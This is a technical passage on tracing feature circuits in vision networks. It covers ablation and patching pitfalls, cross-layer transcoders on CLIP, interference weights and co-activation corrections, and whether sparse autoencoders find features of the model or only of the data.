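In a convolutional network's circuit for "tow truck", wheels and patches of asphalt combine into "wheel on the road". Across the models, the number of concepts shrinks to about two in the final layer, usually one for the object and one for the background. Such a circuit is easy to read and covers a whole class. But the weight reflects only an effect's direction, not its size, so a tiny but consistent effect gets a 1.0, while a large effect on 60% of the segments gets a 0.6.

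Suppressing a discovered concept lowered accuracy faster than suppressing a random direction, which is evidence that the network uses these concepts. The evidence for the connections between concepts is weaker. Concepts with stronger paths to the class tended to produce higher class scores when the network was given only their segments, but this correlation doesn't show that removing the "wheel" concept would weaken "wheel on the road".

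#### Channels in a network with known concepts

Rajaram and colleagues score the connection from neuron $u$ to neuron $d$ in the next layer as

$$\text{score}(u \to d) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\,|u(x)|\,\frac{\partial \lVert d(x) \rVert}{\partial u}\,\right]$$

averaged over a few example images. They keep a fixed number of neurons per layer and sweep up and down the layers, reselecting neurons until the circuit stops changing. On 100 photographs of cars, the method recovered all the neurons in InceptionV1's hand-traced car circuit and found several more car detectors.

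Their most informative test uses a network whose intermediate concepts they knew. They placed pictures from two ImageNet classes side by side on a plain background and retrained InceptionV1 to name the pair, such as "tabby-pajama". Then they found the tabby circuit and cut it between two layers. They set its neurons in the earlier layer to zero and restored every next-layer neuron outside the circuit to its original value, so the cut affected only the circuit's connections.

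Accuracy fell on the pairs that included a tabby and rose slightly on the others. When they cut the sports-car circuit and showed the network a sports car with a loafer, it divided its prediction about equally among the classes with loafers, so it still recognized the loafer but not the car. Cutting circuits chosen by weight size had almost no effect, which agrees with what Hamblin and colleagues found when pruning.

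The side-by-side pictures make this an easy case because the two concepts never overlap and the label is just both names. A boat's parts also have to be in the right places. The method also requires the same number of neurons in each layer the researcher specifies, even if a feature has three sources in one layer and thirty in the next.

The residual replacement study rebuilt this scoring rule from its published description and applied it to dictionary features. The rule scored slightly higher than the backward search on causality (57.2% against 54.5%) but much lower on faithfulness (56.3% against 94.1%). The difference makes sense because the rule ranks features by their effect on the next layer and does not use the class score. The lower faithfulness matters less to someone who wants to know the sources of one feature and not what determines the final label.

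#### Zeroing one neuron at a time

Kwon and colleagues measure connections most directly. They set a source neuron's activation to zero and record how much the activation of each neuron in the next layer falls. For a given photograph, they start with the neurons for which it ranks in the top 1% of the dataset by activation, then follow strong connections forwards. One photograph of a scoreboard produced 17 circuits, including ones for sky, flags and a clock.

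They also require the two neurons to share top-activating images, to remove connections that people can't make sense of. This filter makes it harder to find how a feature is built from different parts. A wheel detector's top images may show bicycles and a car detector's may show whole cars, so the filter could discard a real connection between them. It favours pairs that respond to the same thing, although ablation was meant to go beyond this kind of co-activation. In their user study of 33 people, over 90% found the connections appropriate, but selecting neurons that share top images would produce that result anyway.

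Across four convolutional networks, ablating the circuits lowered the class score by 8.60 on average. Ablating the same number of random neurons lowered it by 2.35, and ablating neurons outside the circuits lowered it by 1.74. The circuits therefore contain neurons that matter for the prediction, but a drop in the class score can't show that these neurons affect one another.

### Position and attention

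The residual replacement model averages each feature over all the patches, which makes the diagrams readable but discards position. A photograph with windows above wheels and an edited copy with the wheels on top would have identical averages if the same features fired equally strongly in both. The gradient calculation uses the features' locations, but summing over pairs of tokens removes them from the result. A circuit can therefore show that wheels and windows both contribute to a car feature without showing whether the network requires the windows to be on top. The position detectors restore only part of this information.

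The diagrams also leave out the attention and MLP blocks. The gradients pass through both, so each connection includes their effects, but a line from "whisker" to "cat's face" doesn't show which attention head moved the whisker information to the face. Żukowska and colleagues' circuits, by contrast, show the routes between heads and MLP blocks but not what information they carry. Cross-layer transcoders provide part of the missing information by describing the MLP blocks with sparse features.

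### Activations that no photograph produces

Silencing a network's wheel detector while it processes a picture of a car leaves an activation that represents the other car parts but no wheels. Perhaps no photograph would produce this activation. The later layers have never processed one like it, so we may learn little from their response about how they treat ordinary cars.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention push activations outside their natural range. This can be harmless, for instance when the change lies in a direction that later layers ignore, but it is a serious problem when the unnatural activation triggers a computation that the network wouldn't otherwise use. The same intervention can also be harmless for one claim and misleading for another. For example, it may be safe to conclude that silencing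 wheels changes the output, but not that the network uses wheels to recognise cars.

Patching in activations from a second real image keeps each replaced value realistic, but the combination may still be unnatural, with the wheels of one picture and the body of another. It helps if the two images differ only slightly. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* cites earlier work which found that patching estimates also include interactions between components, and that these grow with the distance between the original and patched activations. Important ablations are worth repeating with two or three baselines, because a connection that appears only when values are replaced with zero may be an artefact of that choice.

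### A patch that works for the wrong reason

Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, describe a more surprising failure. It arises when someone patches a single direction instead of a whole activation. With a direction $v$ of length 1, patching from image A into image B gives

$$b' = b + (v \cdot a - v \cdot b)\,v$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the two activations. The patched vector matches A along $v$ and B in every other direction.

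A layer with two neurons can show the problem. Neuron 1 distinguishes boats from other pictures, but no later layer uses it. Neuron 2 can raise the boat score, but it is zero for every picture. The network recognises boats through neurons outside this layer. The layer's activations are $a = (1, 0)$ for a boat and $b = (-1, 0)$ for a picture without one.

If we now patch along the diagonal, $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, the projections differ by $\sqrt{2}$, so the patch adds $(1, 1)$, giving $b' = (0, 1)$. Neuron 2 becomes active and the boat score rises. This layer plays no part in recognising boats, but the patch makes it look as though the diagonal direction carries the network's boat information. Patching the whole activation would give $(1, 0)$ and leave the boat score unchanged.

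Makelov and colleagues call neuron 1's direction disconnected and neuron 2's dormant. Patching either direction alone has no effect, but patching along their sum does, because the difference along the disconnected direction activates the dormant one.

They found the same thing in GPT-2 Small, a language model. The model has to finish a sentence in which two named people go to a shop and one hands something to the other, whose name is the right answer. They used an optimiser to find the direction in one MLP layer that most changed the answer when patched. Patching it reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, while patching the entire MLP layer had no such effect (−8%). After they removed the part of the direction that later layers can't read, the reduction shrank to 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream passed the same check, as its reduction only fell from 140.7% to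 127.5%, where anything above 100% reverses the preference.

Makelov and colleagues expect this to be common, but *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) contests that. The risk seems greatest for directions optimised to change the output, especially on a small dataset. The residual replacement model's features are less at risk because an autoencoder learns its directions by reconstructing activations, and because the model works in the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues consider patching safer. A dictionary direction can still mix a part that affects later layers with a part that does not.

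Two checks from the language-model experiment also apply to vision. The researcher can patch the whole activation and see whether the effect remains. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that this patch involves no learned direction. If the effect disappears, the direction is suspect, although other information in the full activation could also have cancelled the effect. Where the next step is a known matrix, as at the output of an MLP block, the researcher can also remove the part of the direction that the matrix sends to zero and patch again. If the boat direction really feeds the later layers, it should lose little of its effect.

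## Finding connections that hold across images

The Granny Smith circuit describes only one photograph of an apple. Its connection from "green" to the apple feature may reflect a rule that the network applies to every apple, or it may matter only in that photograph. To claim that a network builds its boat feature from hull features, a researcher needs connections that hold across images. The weights of a convolutional network provide some of these directly. For vision transformers, researchers now train a second model whose weights connect one sparse feature to another.

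### Why one image is not enough

A line in a per-image circuit usually stands for a product of two numbers:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is how strongly the source feature fires on this photograph, and $w_{s \to t}$ is how much each unit of that activation adds to the target feature. If a hull feature fires at strength 4 and has a weight of 0.5 to a boat feature, the line between them has a value of 2, and there is no line if the hull feature doesn't fire.

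The weight between two features can also differ between images. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) traced circuits in Gemma 3 4B, a model that answers questions about pictures. To make the contributions add up exactly, they froze the attention patterns and rescaling factors at their values for one input. The resulting graph is accurate for that input and perhaps for very similar ones. Another picture would change the attention patterns and therefore the weights between features.

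Averaging the graphs of many images gives a more general result. But Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, point out that this takes a lot of computation and that the average may still depend on the images chosen.

### From autoencoders to cross-layer transcoders

A sparse autoencoder uses a few active features to rebuild the activation it receives. It can identify the features present before and after an MLP block, but not how the block turned one set into the other. A *transcoder* also uses only a few active features, but it predicts the block's output from the block's input. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) explains that this helps separate how a block behaves in general from how it responds to one input.

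Each transcoder feature has an encoder vector, which determines what makes it fire, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the residual stream when it fires. Both vectors are fixed after training, so the dot product of one feature's decoder vector and a later feature's encoder vector is the same for every image. Only how strongly the first feature fires varies from image to image.

An ordinary transcoder covers a single layer, so if "green" persists through six layers, six transcoders may each learn their own version of it. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) gives this duplication as the reason for connecting the layers. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

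*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) developed CLTs for language models. In one example, the graph from single-layer transcoders contained a chain of seven steps in which every feature represented Copenhagen. The CLT reduced the chain to features in the first layer. In two graphs for the same text, the average path from input to output was 3.7 steps with single-layer transcoders and 2.3 with the CLT.

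Shorter paths are easier to read, but they can leave out something the network does. In the Copenhagen example, the single-layer graph also showed Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, which strengthened later Copenhagen features. The CLT graph didn't show this.

### The encoder, the decoders and the loss

Let $x^\ell$ be the input to the MLP block at layer $\ell$ and $y^\ell$ its output. The encoder computes the feature strengths

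$$z^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell\, x^\ell\right)$$

where JumpReLU keeps a value if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise replaces it with zero. The reconstruction adds up contributions from this layer and every earlier one:

$$\hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, z^{\ell'}$$

In a 12-layer transformer, a feature at layer 3 has ten decoder vectors, one for each layer from 3 to 12. The whole CLT has 12 encoder matrices and 78 decoder matrices. With the 6,144 features per layer that Chen and colleagues use, these matrices contain about 425 million numbers, compared with about 57 million weights in the MLP blocks the CLT describes. The CLT is readable despite its size only because few features are active at once.

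Chen and colleagues train all the layers together to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_\ell \lVert y^\ell - \hat{y}^\ell \rVert_2^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_{\ell,i} \tanh\left(c\,\lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^\ell \rVert\, z_i^\ell\right) - \lambda_2 \sum_{\ell,i} h_i^\ell$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises active features, where $W_{\text{dec},i}^\ell$ is all of feature $i$'s decoder vectors joined into one. Because tanh levels off at 1, strengthening an already strong feature adds little to the penalty. Multiplying by the decoders' length prevents training from lowering the penalty just by shrinking strengths and lengthening decoders. In the last term, $h_i^\ell$ is a feature's value before the threshold, and raising it helps keep features from going dead.

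### Replacing the MLP blocks of CLIP

If a CLT describes a network's MLP blocks well, the network should still work when the CLT's reconstructions replace the blocks' outputs. Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) tested this on two sizes of CLIP transformer and three image collections in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* Averaged over layers, the CLTs explained about 85% to 95% of the variance in the MLP outputs, but they explained less in the middle layers. For the transformer with larger patches on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the best type of CLT explained at least 96% in the first and last layers but about 86% around layers 7 to 9, counting from 0.

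They then ran the network with the reconstructions in place, so that an error in one layer affected the input to the next. CLIP classifies an image by finding the class name whose text embedding is closest to the image's. The accuracies below, in per cent, are for the same transformer and type of CLT, with 128 active features per token in each layer:

| Images | Original | Class token, all layers | All tokens, layers 7–11 | All tokens, all layers |
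|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 61.65 | 61.74 | 62.08 | 51.12 |
| COCO | 43.12 | 43.36 | 43.10 | 39.12 |
| ImageNet-100 | 80.42 | 80.86 | 80.44 | 68.90 |

Replacing the MLP outputs only for the class token is a lenient test because the original blocks still process all the patches, and attention can pass their results to the class token. Total accuracy also doesn't reflect every changed prediction. On CIFAR-100, this replacement changed 10.4% of the predictions, while total accuracy rose slightly.

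Replacing layers 7 to 11 did no harm on any of the three collections, even though layers 7 to 9 have the worst reconstruction scores, so the loss from replacing everything doesn't follow those scores. Damage appeared when the replacement began earlier and errors had more layers to accumulate. This matters for tracing complex features because a path from edges to boats has to pass through those layers.

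Single-layer transcoders reproduced the network about as well as CLTs in these tests, so the case for using CLTs in vision depends on how easily researchers can read the connections.

#### Four source layers out of twelve

Because the reconstruction is a sum, Chatzoudis and colleagues could work out how much of it came from each source layer. If layer $i$ contributes the vector $c_i$ to the reconstruction $\hat{y}$, its share is

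$$C_i = \frac{\langle c_i, \hat{y} \rangle}{\lVert \hat{y} \rVert^2}$$

The shares add up to 1, and a layer that works against the total has a negative share. Patch tokens drew mostly on features from their own layer, while the class token drew on features from many layers.

The researchers then kept only the four source layers with the largest shares for each image. Accuracy was 80.56% on ImageNet-100, as good as the original, and 43.02% on COCO, slightly lower than the original. On CIFAR-100 it fell from 61.65% to 59.96%. Removing just the top source layer lowered accuracy on ImageNet-100 to 74.94%.

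This result is narrower than "four layers are enough" might suggest. The researchers changed only the reconstruction of the final MLP block, so the earlier blocks' outputs stayed in the residual stream. They also ranked the layers separately for each image, so the four weren't always the same. They didn't include a comparison with four randomly chosen layers, which would have shown how much the choice mattered.

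### The right output by another route

A large share for layer 3 also doesn't mean that the network's last block reads directly from layer 3, since that block receives only the residual stream just before it. The CLT can predict the block's output from any earlier feature that helps, and in ordinary photographs many features help because they occur together. If fur texture at layer 3 nearly always appears with a dog's head at layer 9, the CLT may learn a connection from fur to layer 9's output, even if the network computes that output from something else.

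Ameisen and colleagues warn that even a perfect reconstruction on the training data wouldn't guarantee *mechanistic faithfulness*, meaning that the CLT uses the same mechanism as the network. In their small language model, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature. When they perturbed the CLT-based copy and the original model in the same way, the changes were similar one layer later (cosine similarity of about 0.8) but diverged over the following layers.

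*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* describes one remedy, Jacobian matching, which penalises a transcoder when small changes to the input affect it differently from the original block. This would make the fur connection less likely, because changing the fur alone would show that the two respond differently.

### Reading a connection from the weights

Chen and colleagues trained CLTs on CLIP, DINO (a vision model that learned without labels) and a transformer trained on ImageNet labels. They define the weight between a source feature $s$ and a later target feature $t$ as

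$$w_{s \to t} = \left\langle \sum_{\ell \in L_{st}} W_{\text{dec}}^{s,\ell},\; W_{\text{enc}}^t \right\rangle$$

where $L_{st}$ contains the layers from the source's own layer up to the one before the target's. The sum is everything that one unit of the source writes to the residual stream before the target reads it. The inner product is how much of this the target picks up. The formula is the same one that Ameisen and colleagues derived for language models.

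Suppose a residual stream has only two numbers. A source at layer 3 writes (1, 0) at that layer and (1, 1) at layer 4, and a target at layer 5 has the encoder (0.5, 1). The source has written (2, 1) in total, so the weight, which is calculated without using any images, is $2 \times 0.5 + 1 \times 1 = 2.0$.

The formula covers only the direct route from source to target at the same token. It leaves out routes where attention moves information between patches, or from a patch to the class token. A wheel in one patch and a window in another can both contribute to a single car feature only through such routes. The weights therefore can't show whether the windows have to be above the wheels, and they may miss the main path from the wheel feature to the car feature.

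### Large weights that do nothing

Thousands of features share a residual stream with 768 numbers, so their directions overlap and nearly every source feature has some weight to every later target feature. Some of these weights are large even though the two features never fire together, which Ameisen and colleagues call *interference*. When they listed the largest weights of a feature for naming games, many of the connected features had no clear relation to games.

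Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, showed that such weights can be harmful as well as useless. They trained a one-layer language model and measured how its errors changed when they removed individual weights. The largest direct weight from the word fragment "IN" made the model more likely to predict "utions" next, although "utions" never followed "IN" in the training text. Whenever this weight affected the model's prediction, it made the prediction worse.

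A weight's raw size was a poor guide to its importance, though some of the largest weights did help. When the researchers ranked weights by their effect on the output, they could remove the least effective 70% with almost no loss. The remaining model still wasn't readable, because about half of all the weights they sampled helped the predictions on average.

### Weighting by co-activation

To reduce interference, Chen and colleagues multiply each weight by how often the two features fire together:

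$$\hat{w}_{s \to t} = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{1}(a_s > 0)\,\mathbf{1}(a_t > 0)\right] w_{s \to t}$$

The expectation is the fraction of cases in which both features are on. Here are three invented sources for a boat feature:

| Source | Weight | Fires with "boat" | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piano keys | 2.0 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Hull | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Blue sky | 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.024 |

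Piano keys would be the main source of "boat" by raw weight. The correction puts the hull first, as intended. But it also ranks blue sky above piano keys, even though its weight is 20 times smaller, because blue sky appears in so many boat pictures. Ameisen and colleagues likewise found that many tiny weights got high scores under a related correction, which also accounts for how strongly the features fire.

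The correction can also discard real connections. If the first source were "anchor" instead of "piano keys", the numbers could be identical and the score would still be 0.02, even though a visible anchor might be strong evidence of a boat.

Co-activation scores are worst at capturing inhibition. A feature that reliably switches off another will rarely fire together with it, so their score will be close to zero however strong the connection. In InceptionV1, the paths for left-facing and right-facing dog heads inhibit each other, and a co-activation score would miss much of that part of the circuit.

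### Global and per-image circuits

The weighted connections between all features form what Chen and colleagues call the *global concept circuit*. It is far too large to draw, so they extract a smaller graph for each class:

1. Run the network on images of the class and select the last-layer features that fire most strongly.
2. Add the earlier features with the strongest weighted connections to them.
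3. Repeat from the newly added features until no more qualify.

They also build an *instance concept circuit* for single images, using feature strengths and gradients in place of the fixed weights. For a photograph of a school bus, the circuit runs from colours and grid textures through wheels and windows to "working vehicle" and "school bus". In all three networks, these circuits were more faithful than circuits from sparse autoencoders with the same dictionary size and sparsity.

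The per-image circuit shows that wheels contributed to this prediction, while the global circuit suggests which features tend to contribute to "school bus" in general, including some that this photograph doesn't contain.

### Ablating the top concepts

To test the global circuit, Chen and colleagues took 50 random ImageNet classes and, for each class, replaced the ten earlier concepts with the highest scores by their means. They compared this with ablating ten concepts chosen at random, by raw weight alone or by co-activation alone. The accuracies were:

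| Network | No ablation | Random | Raw weight | Co-activation | Weight × co-activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| DINO | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Trained on labels | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.44 |

For CLIP, multiplying weight by co-activation found concepts that mattered far more than those found by either number alone. If the score only reflected which features appear in the same pictures, co-activation alone should have done about as well. This is good evidence that the CLT's weights contain information about the network that the co-activation counts lack.

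The random comparison is less informative than it looks because only about 35 of the 6,144 features are active at a time, so ten random concepts will mostly be absent from the images. Ablating them also raised CLIP's accuracy by 0.06, which is odd and makes it hard to put much weight on small differences elsewhere in the table, such as the 0.05 between the product and the raw weight for DINO.

DINO's accuracy fell only from 0.76 to 0.62 even with the full score. DINO may spread the evidence for a class over more features, so losing ten of them matters less. The CLT may also describe DINO less well, because the researchers chose its sparsity and dictionary size in tests on a CLIP model and used the same settings for every network.

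Comparing the three networks, they report that CLIP's strongest connections lie between deep layers and DINO's between shallow and middle ones, and they link this difference to what each model is good at. The explanation is plausible, but the scores it relies on were a weaker guide to what matters in DINO than in CLIP.

The test also measures class accuracy, which can't show that one feature feeds another. To confirm a connection from "hull" to "boat", a researcher would have to ablate the hull feature on many images, record the boat feature's response and compare the drop with the drop expected from the weight. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their global graphs don't fully capture causal relations.

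### How much the circuit depends on the images

The global circuit's connections use corrected weights $\hat{w}$, which depend on the collection of images used to compute the correction. Chen and colleagues describe the circuit as input-invariant, but that is true only of the raw weights $w$, which don't change once the CLT is trained.

Suppose a water feature has a weight of 0.5 to the boat feature, and the two fire together in 20% of a collection's photographs. The score is 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.10. In a collection of photographs of boats in sheds and car parks, the two might fire together in only 2%, and the score would fall to 0.01. The network hasn't changed, and it would still rely on water just as much on photographs of the sea.

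The corrected circuit is therefore better described as fixed for a given collection of images. It doesn't change from one photograph to the next, which is an advantage over a per-image circuit, but correlations in the collection influence which connections look important. These correlations can't create a connection where the weight is exactly zero. In practice, however, overlapping directions give almost every pair some weight, so frequent co-activation can make a weak connection rank above a strong one.

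Using the raw weights would not remove the influence of the data either, because the CLT learned them from ImageNet activations. The fur example shows how a correlation could enter the weights during training, before anyone applies a correction.

The ablation result reduces this worry but doesn't remove it. It shows that the score measures more than co-occurrence, but the test photographs also came from ImageNet and share many of the training images' coincidences. A stronger test would compute the scores on one collection and run the ablations on another in which things that usually appear together, such as boats and water, often don't. It would also help to report the weight and the co-activation separately, as Chen and colleagues do when they search for shortcuts.

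### Circuits for abstract concepts

If circuits mostly repeated the statistics of their training data, their most important features should represent whatever appears most often with the target in that data. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, an October 2026 study, tested a version of this idea. The researchers asked how CLIP and DINOv2 recognise icons for abstract concepts such as "angry", which has no appearance of its own but which people often depict with fire or a scowling face.

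They used single-layer transcoders and traced a separate circuit for each image, so their results describe many local circuits rather than one global circuit. To measure a feature's importance, they gave the target concept a value of 1 and passed it backwards, dividing it at each step in proportion to the positive contributions. For example, if the target is "angry", and "fire" adds 3 to it while "face" adds 1, "fire" receives 0.75 and "face" receives 0.25. If all of the positive input to "fire" comes from "red", then "red" also receives 0.75 by that route.

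For CLIP, the researchers compared the importance of each concrete concept with how strongly its name was associated with the abstract word in the training captions. The average rank correlation was only about 0.07. After correcting for the number of tests, they found a significant correlation for at most 5.2% of the abstract concepts, depending on how many images they used for each. So the things that captions often mention alongside "angry" were not generally the ones that mattered most in the circuits for "angry".

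The circuits affected the predictions. When the researchers added strong noise to the features on paths that carried half the total importance, the probability of the correct concept fell about sevenfold. Noise in matched random features had far less effect. Human annotators judged that 74.6% of the important links had a specific relation to the target, compared with 22.9% when the researchers paired the same kinds of concepts with the wrong targets.

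Replacing all 12 of CLIP's MLP blocks with transcoders lowered accuracy on the icons only from 74.3% to 72.9%, a much smaller loss than Chatzoudis and colleagues saw on CIFAR-100. But these transcoders kept 1,024 features active per token to reconstruct only 768 numbers, which probably explains part of the better fit.

The researchers conclude that the circuits reflect the model's internal organisation more than simple co-occurrence in captions. The weak correlation supports this, but measurement noise could also have lowered the correlation. The researchers named the features by correlating their activations with labels from a language model, so any wrong name would assign importance to the wrong word.

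Captions also leave out much of what pictures contain. Someone who posts a picture of an angry face may never mention that it is red, so "red" and "angry" could often occur together in the images but rarely in the captions. The result is therefore weak evidence about the correlations that affect the global circuit, which are between features that fire on the same images. A test of those correlations would compare each feature's importance with how often it fires alongside the target in CLIP's training images.

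## Checking that a feature belongs to the network and not only to the data

Correlations in the photographs can mislead a researcher before any tracing begins, because they affect which features a sparse autoencoder learns. The autoencoder trains only on activations, which depend on both the network and the photographs, and nothing in its training separates their effects.

Chughtai and Bushnaq raised this objection in January 2025 in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post written at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. They distinguish *features of the activations*, which give the shortest description of the activations at a layer, from *features of the model*, which give the simplest account of what the network computes. If we draw each feature as a point and each influence on a later feature as a line, the features of the model are the set that needs the fewest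 lines. Chughtai and Bushnaq argue that methods which decompose one layer at a time are likely to find features of the activations. The connections between these features can look complicated even if the network's own computation is simple.

### Unused, divided and leftover structure

In the first of their four cases, a network's inputs follow a curve that its computation does not use. Photographs contain far more regularities of this kind than a finite network can learn to use. Activations are transformed photographs, so many of the unused regularities survive in them. Describing the activations fully could therefore be harder than describing the network.

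Even when the network uses a pattern, a dictionary may divide it differently than the network does. Suppose the activations follow a curve through ten dimensions. An autoencoder with 500 dictionary entries might cut the curve into 500 short segments, while the network approximates it with 100 directions, coarsely in most places and very finely in a few important ones. The activations alone don't show where the network's computation requires finer divisions.

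This may be true of the extra curve features that Gorton found in InceptionV1. Orientation varies continuously, so a dictionary with more entries could divide it more finely whether or not later layers distinguish those orientations.

A third case concerns by-products of a computation. The simplified boundary detector described earlier has two neurons, $A = \max(0, x)$ and $B = \max(0, -x)$, and the next layer uses only their sum. If $x$ is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the difference $A - B$ has four times the variance of the sum. Principal component analysis ranks directions by variance, so it would put the unused difference first. A sparse autoencoder with two entries would probably learn $A$ and $B$ separately, because only one of them is active at a time.

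Chughtai and Bushnaq use a similar example in which ten neurons together approximate $x^2$ and only one direction matters. A reader who tried the example found that the second principal component came fairly close to $x^2$. Another reader pointed out that the gradient of the output with respect to the activations gives the right direction immediately. In the boundary detector, that gradient is (1, 1) on every image. The gradient contains information about the next layer that the activations lack.

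In a real layer, the weights would be harder to inspect because many such computations overlap. The post describes a hypothetical layer in which 40,000 neurons compute 80,000 functions, each using ten neurons. An autoencoder might find directions there that all seem to make some sense, because each would fire on images related to some function, but still miss the directions that matter.

### Colour and shape

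The remaining case is the most relevant to tracing complex features. A layer represents red squares, red circles, blue squares and blue circles with four numbers, one each for red, blue, square and circle. A red square is (1, 0, 1, 0) and a blue circle is (0, 1, 0, 1). Later layers use colour and shape separately.

An autoencoder with four entries could learn red, blue, square and circle. It could also learn one merged entry for each kind of object:

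| | Separate entries | Merged entries |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | red, blue, square, circle | red square, red circle, blue square, blue circle |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Active entries per object | 2 | 1 |
| Sum of strengths per object | 2 | 1.41 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every object perfectly, so they differ only in their sparsity penalty, which is lower for the merged entries. The sums in the last row assume that every direction has length 1, so a red square has a strength of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, on its merged entry. Raising the sparsity penalty increases the merged dictionary's advantage. A TopK autoencoder with $k = 1$ can reconstruct the objects only with merged entries, and with $k = 2$ its loss is the same for both dictionaries.

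To find out which dictionary matches the network, we have to look at later units. Suppose a fire-engine unit computes 2 × red and a window unit computes 3 × square:

| Object | Fire-engine unit | Window unit |
|---|---|---|
| Red square | 2 | 3 |
| Red circle | 2 | 0 |
| Blue square | 0 | 3 |
| Blue circle | 0 | 0 |

The fire-engine unit responds equally to red squares and red circles, so it uses only colour. The window unit uses only shape. A circuit diagram with separate entries for colour and shape needs two lines, one from red to the fire-engine unit and one from square to the window unit. If each entry combines a colour and a shape, the diagram needs four lines. With ten colours and ten shapes, the fire-engine unit alone would need ten, one for each kind of red object.

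A simple ablation wouldn't expose the mistake. Removing "red square" from the activation for a red square lowers both units to zero, so the merged entry looks like a real feature with two effects. Removing only the red direction lowers the fire-engine unit to zero and leaves the window unit at 3, but the merged dictionary has no entry for red, so a researcher using it might never try this.

A later unit that fires only for red squares is harder to interpret. Suppose it computes $\max(0, \text{red} + \text{square} - 1)$. Before the network sets negative values to zero, the sums for the four objects in the table are 1, 0, 0 and −1. Changing red to blue lowers the sum by 1 whatever the shape, so the earlier layer supplies colour and shape separately and this unit combines them. After negative values are set to zero, the response is 1 for a red square and 0 for the other objects. This seems to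 support the merged dictionary, but that dictionary places the red-square feature one layer too early.

The same thing could have happened in the Granny Smith circuit, where a dictionary feature for the apple appears at layer 9 with both colour and shape among its sources. Once "green" and "round fruit" are both in the residual stream, sparsity can lead a sparse autoencoder to merge them whether or not the network has. But the dictionary kept them separate at layer 8, so sparsity evidently didn't force a merger there. Testing the inputs of later units would help show where the network combines them.

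Chughtai and Bushnaq don't claim that autoencoders always merge features. If a picture contains $n$ colours and $n$ shapes in every combination, it activates $2n$ separate entries or $n^2$ merged ones. With three of each, that is six separate entries or nine merged ones, so sparsity favours the separate entries. A limited dictionary size can also favour them, because ten colours and ten shapes need only 20 separate entries but 100 merged ones. However, the sparser dictionary doesn't necessarily match the network.

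### Replies to the argument

The most obvious check is to intervene on the feature. Ablation can expose a regularity that the network doesn't use, so it works fairly well in the first case. It doesn't help in the colour-and-shape case, because ablating "red square" has exactly the effects we would expect from the label. A direction that is merely close to one the network uses would also pass this test.

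A reader of the post proposed two further controls. The first destroys structure in the data, for example by training a probe on shuffled labels, as in the control tasks described earlier, or an autoencoder on random word sequences. For vision, one could shuffle patches between photographs. If the method still finds convincing features, its success on real data means little. The second control destroys structure in the network by replacing its learned weights with random ones. A careful version keeps some properties of each weight matrix, such as its overall scale, so that the autoencoder doesn't fail merely because the activations have become tiny.

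Another reader questioned whether a merged dictionary is a mistake. "Red square" and "red circle" describe real properties of the images, and adding their effects on the fire-engine unit recovers the effect of red. A description at a different level from the network's own can still be useful, especially since we didn't know beforehand which concepts the network represents.

Bushnaq replied that this defence applies equally well to neurons. They represent the activations without error, and one could recover every feature from them by examining later layers. A dictionary's whole task is supposed to be working out how to regroup the neurons. The reader answered that human-readable names are valuable even if the grouping is wrong.

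Both points seem right, but for different purposes. A merged entry can show whether a layer contains information about red squares, but it can't show where the network combines red with square, because the dictionary may have merged them instead. Chughtai and Bushnaq say that their argument isn't conclusive.

### Random networks and random dictionaries

The best measurements of how much these problems matter come from language models and synthetic data. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. For some copies, they drew each matrix's weights with the same mean and variance as the original matrix.

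In many settings, trained and random networks had about the same automated interpretability scores and did about equally well on the usual measures of reconstruction. Scores fell close to chance when the researchers gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared, so the test was not so easy that anything could pass.

The features themselves did differ. Those from random networks tended to fire on one word or a few at every depth, while those from trained networks fired on a wider range of words in later layers, as one would expect if later features were more abstract. The gap in scores was also larger for small models. Heap and colleagues therefore conclude only that a high average score doesn't show that autoencoders find something real in trained networks. They don't conclude that autoencoders find nothing real there.

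Random layers may preserve, and perhaps strengthen, sparse structure that is already in the input, and this is likely in vision networks too. In Hermann and Lampinen's experiments, colour was already perfectly readable in an untrained AlexNet, so an autoencoder trained on its activations could probably find a reasonably good "red" feature.

The metrics seem to be the problem, not the random-network control. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looked for features in the individual dimensions of three language models, without an autoencoder. The trained models scored 0.76 to 0.84 and their untrained copies 0.60 to 0.68, where 0.5 is chance. In two of the untrained models, none of the 175 features passed the threshold for discovery, and in the third only 11 did.

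#### Recovering features that are known

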